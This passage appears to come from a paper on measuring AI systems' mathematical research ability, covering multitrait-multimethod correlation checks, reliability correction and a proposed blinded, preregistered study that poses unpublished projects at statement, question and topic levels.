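These evaluations fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a good result on any one. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a way to check for such agreement by measuring several abilities or traits, each in several formats, and arranging all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two tests of the same ability in different formats should agree more than two tests of different abilities in the same format.

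Suppose researchers want to know whether proving given statements and choosing good questions are separate abilities in AI systems. They test each ability with a short written exercise and with a week-long project. The table shows two invented sets of correlations across systems.

| Pair of tests | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving: exercise and project | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Choosing questions: exercise and project | 0.70 | 0.30 |
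| Exercises: proving and choosing questions | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Projects: proving and choosing questions | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Proving exercise and choosing-questions project | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Proving project and choosing-questions exercise | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Pattern A supports the view that proving and choosing questions are separate abilities. A system that proves things well in exercises also does so in projects, but its skill at proving is a poor guide to how well it chooses questions. In Pattern B the scores depend on the format, so systems that do well in one kind of exercise do well in the other, perhaps because they write the sort of short answer that graders like. This pattern shows that the tests are poor measures of two abilities, but not that there is only one. If all six correlations were around 0.8, one ability might underlie all the scores, as the weaker version of Premise 3 suggests,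 or larger models might be better at both proving and choosing questions.

Noisy judging can make two abilities look more separate than they are. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Suppose scores on proving theorems and on choosing good questions correlate at 0.40, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, so much of the apparent difference between the abilities came from judges disagreeing about which questions were good.

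The correlational checks that Freiesleben recommends also need many systems. With ten systems, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.92. This interval assumes that the systems are independent, but many are versions of the same few models. At present, the checks could therefore reveal only large differences. An experiment that changes the task while keeping the system the same needs fewer systems.

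### A design for mathematics

Such an experiment could use unpublished problems, as First Proof did, and remove the specification step by step. Forty teams of mathematicians, five from each of eight fields, would each contribute a finished but unpublished research project. Each team would deposit its paper and a note on what was new in it and how long the work took. The teams would not discuss the work with any AI system that might retain the data, a condition First Proof also set for its contributors.

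The organizers would then pose each project at three levels. If the project had been the repair of Euler's formula, the tasks might be:

- *Statement given:* Prove that V − E + F = 2 − 2g for a surface with g holes. (The task includes every definition the authors introduced.)
- *Question given:* How do the numbers of corners, edges and faces depend on the shape of a solid?
- *Topic only:* Here is what mathematicians know about solids with flat faces. Find something worth knowing about them and prove it.

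A solver that is given the statement to prove only has to find a proof. If it is given only the question, it must also find the answer and any concepts the answer needs. If it is given only the topic, it must choose the question too.

A fresh copy of the AI system would attempt each of the 120 tasks on a fixed budget and without human help. For comparison, mathematicians from neighboring fields would get two weeks per task and could use anything except AI models. No one would see the same project at two levels, because the statement given at one level reveals the answer to the question asked at another. The comparison would take 240 weeks of mathematicians' time, so the study would be expensive.

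Three referees would assess each paper without knowing who wrote it. Editors would put all the papers in the same format, and the referees would guess whether each author was a person or an AI system. If they guessed right much more than half the time, the blinding would have failed. A paper would succeed at the statement level if its proof was correct. At the other two levels, it would also have to be good enough for a specialist journal. The referees would also assess the teams' original papers, to show how strict their judgments were.

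Before the test began, the organizers would publish which results would count against each premise, because almost any pattern of scores can seem to fit a favored theory afterward.

To test Premise 1, they would first score the statement-level proofs with an AI grader, as a cheap benchmark might, and add ten statements the contributors knew to be false. It would count against the premise if the referees rejected more than a fifth of the proofs the grader passed, or if the system claimed to prove several of the false statements.

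For Premise 2, four of the eight fields would be common in existing benchmarks and the other four would be rare. The results would count against the premise if the system matched people in the common fields but fell far behind them in the rare ones, even when given the statement. A study of mathematics can test only part of this premise, so the organizers would also need to set similar problems in subjects such as epidemiology and contract law.

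Premise 3 depends on how performance changes between levels. Suppose these are the numbers of successes out of 40:

| | Statement given | Question given | Topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| People | 24 | 20 | 16 |

The system is better than people at proving given statements, but its success rate falls by 65 percentage points from the first level to the last, while theirs falls by 20. If we treat the four results as independent, the 45-point difference between these falls has a standard error of √[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 40], or about 14 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 72. This would be strong evidence against Premise 3. If the system had instead scored 32, 28 and 24, it would have kept its lead as the specification disappeared, and the premise would look much more plausible.

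Before attributing a large fall in performance to a lack of ability, the organizers should repeat some tasks with a harness that makes the system use its whole budget and reconsider failed approaches. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did neither reliably. If the harness closed the gap, the system's failure to do these things on its own would explain the fall.

The papers would also contain new definitions, some written by people and some by the system. Researchers could test these definitions on problems they had set aside, then check after three years and again after ten whether other mathematicians were using them. To compare people and the system fairly, researchers would look at how often each produced a definition that others adopted.
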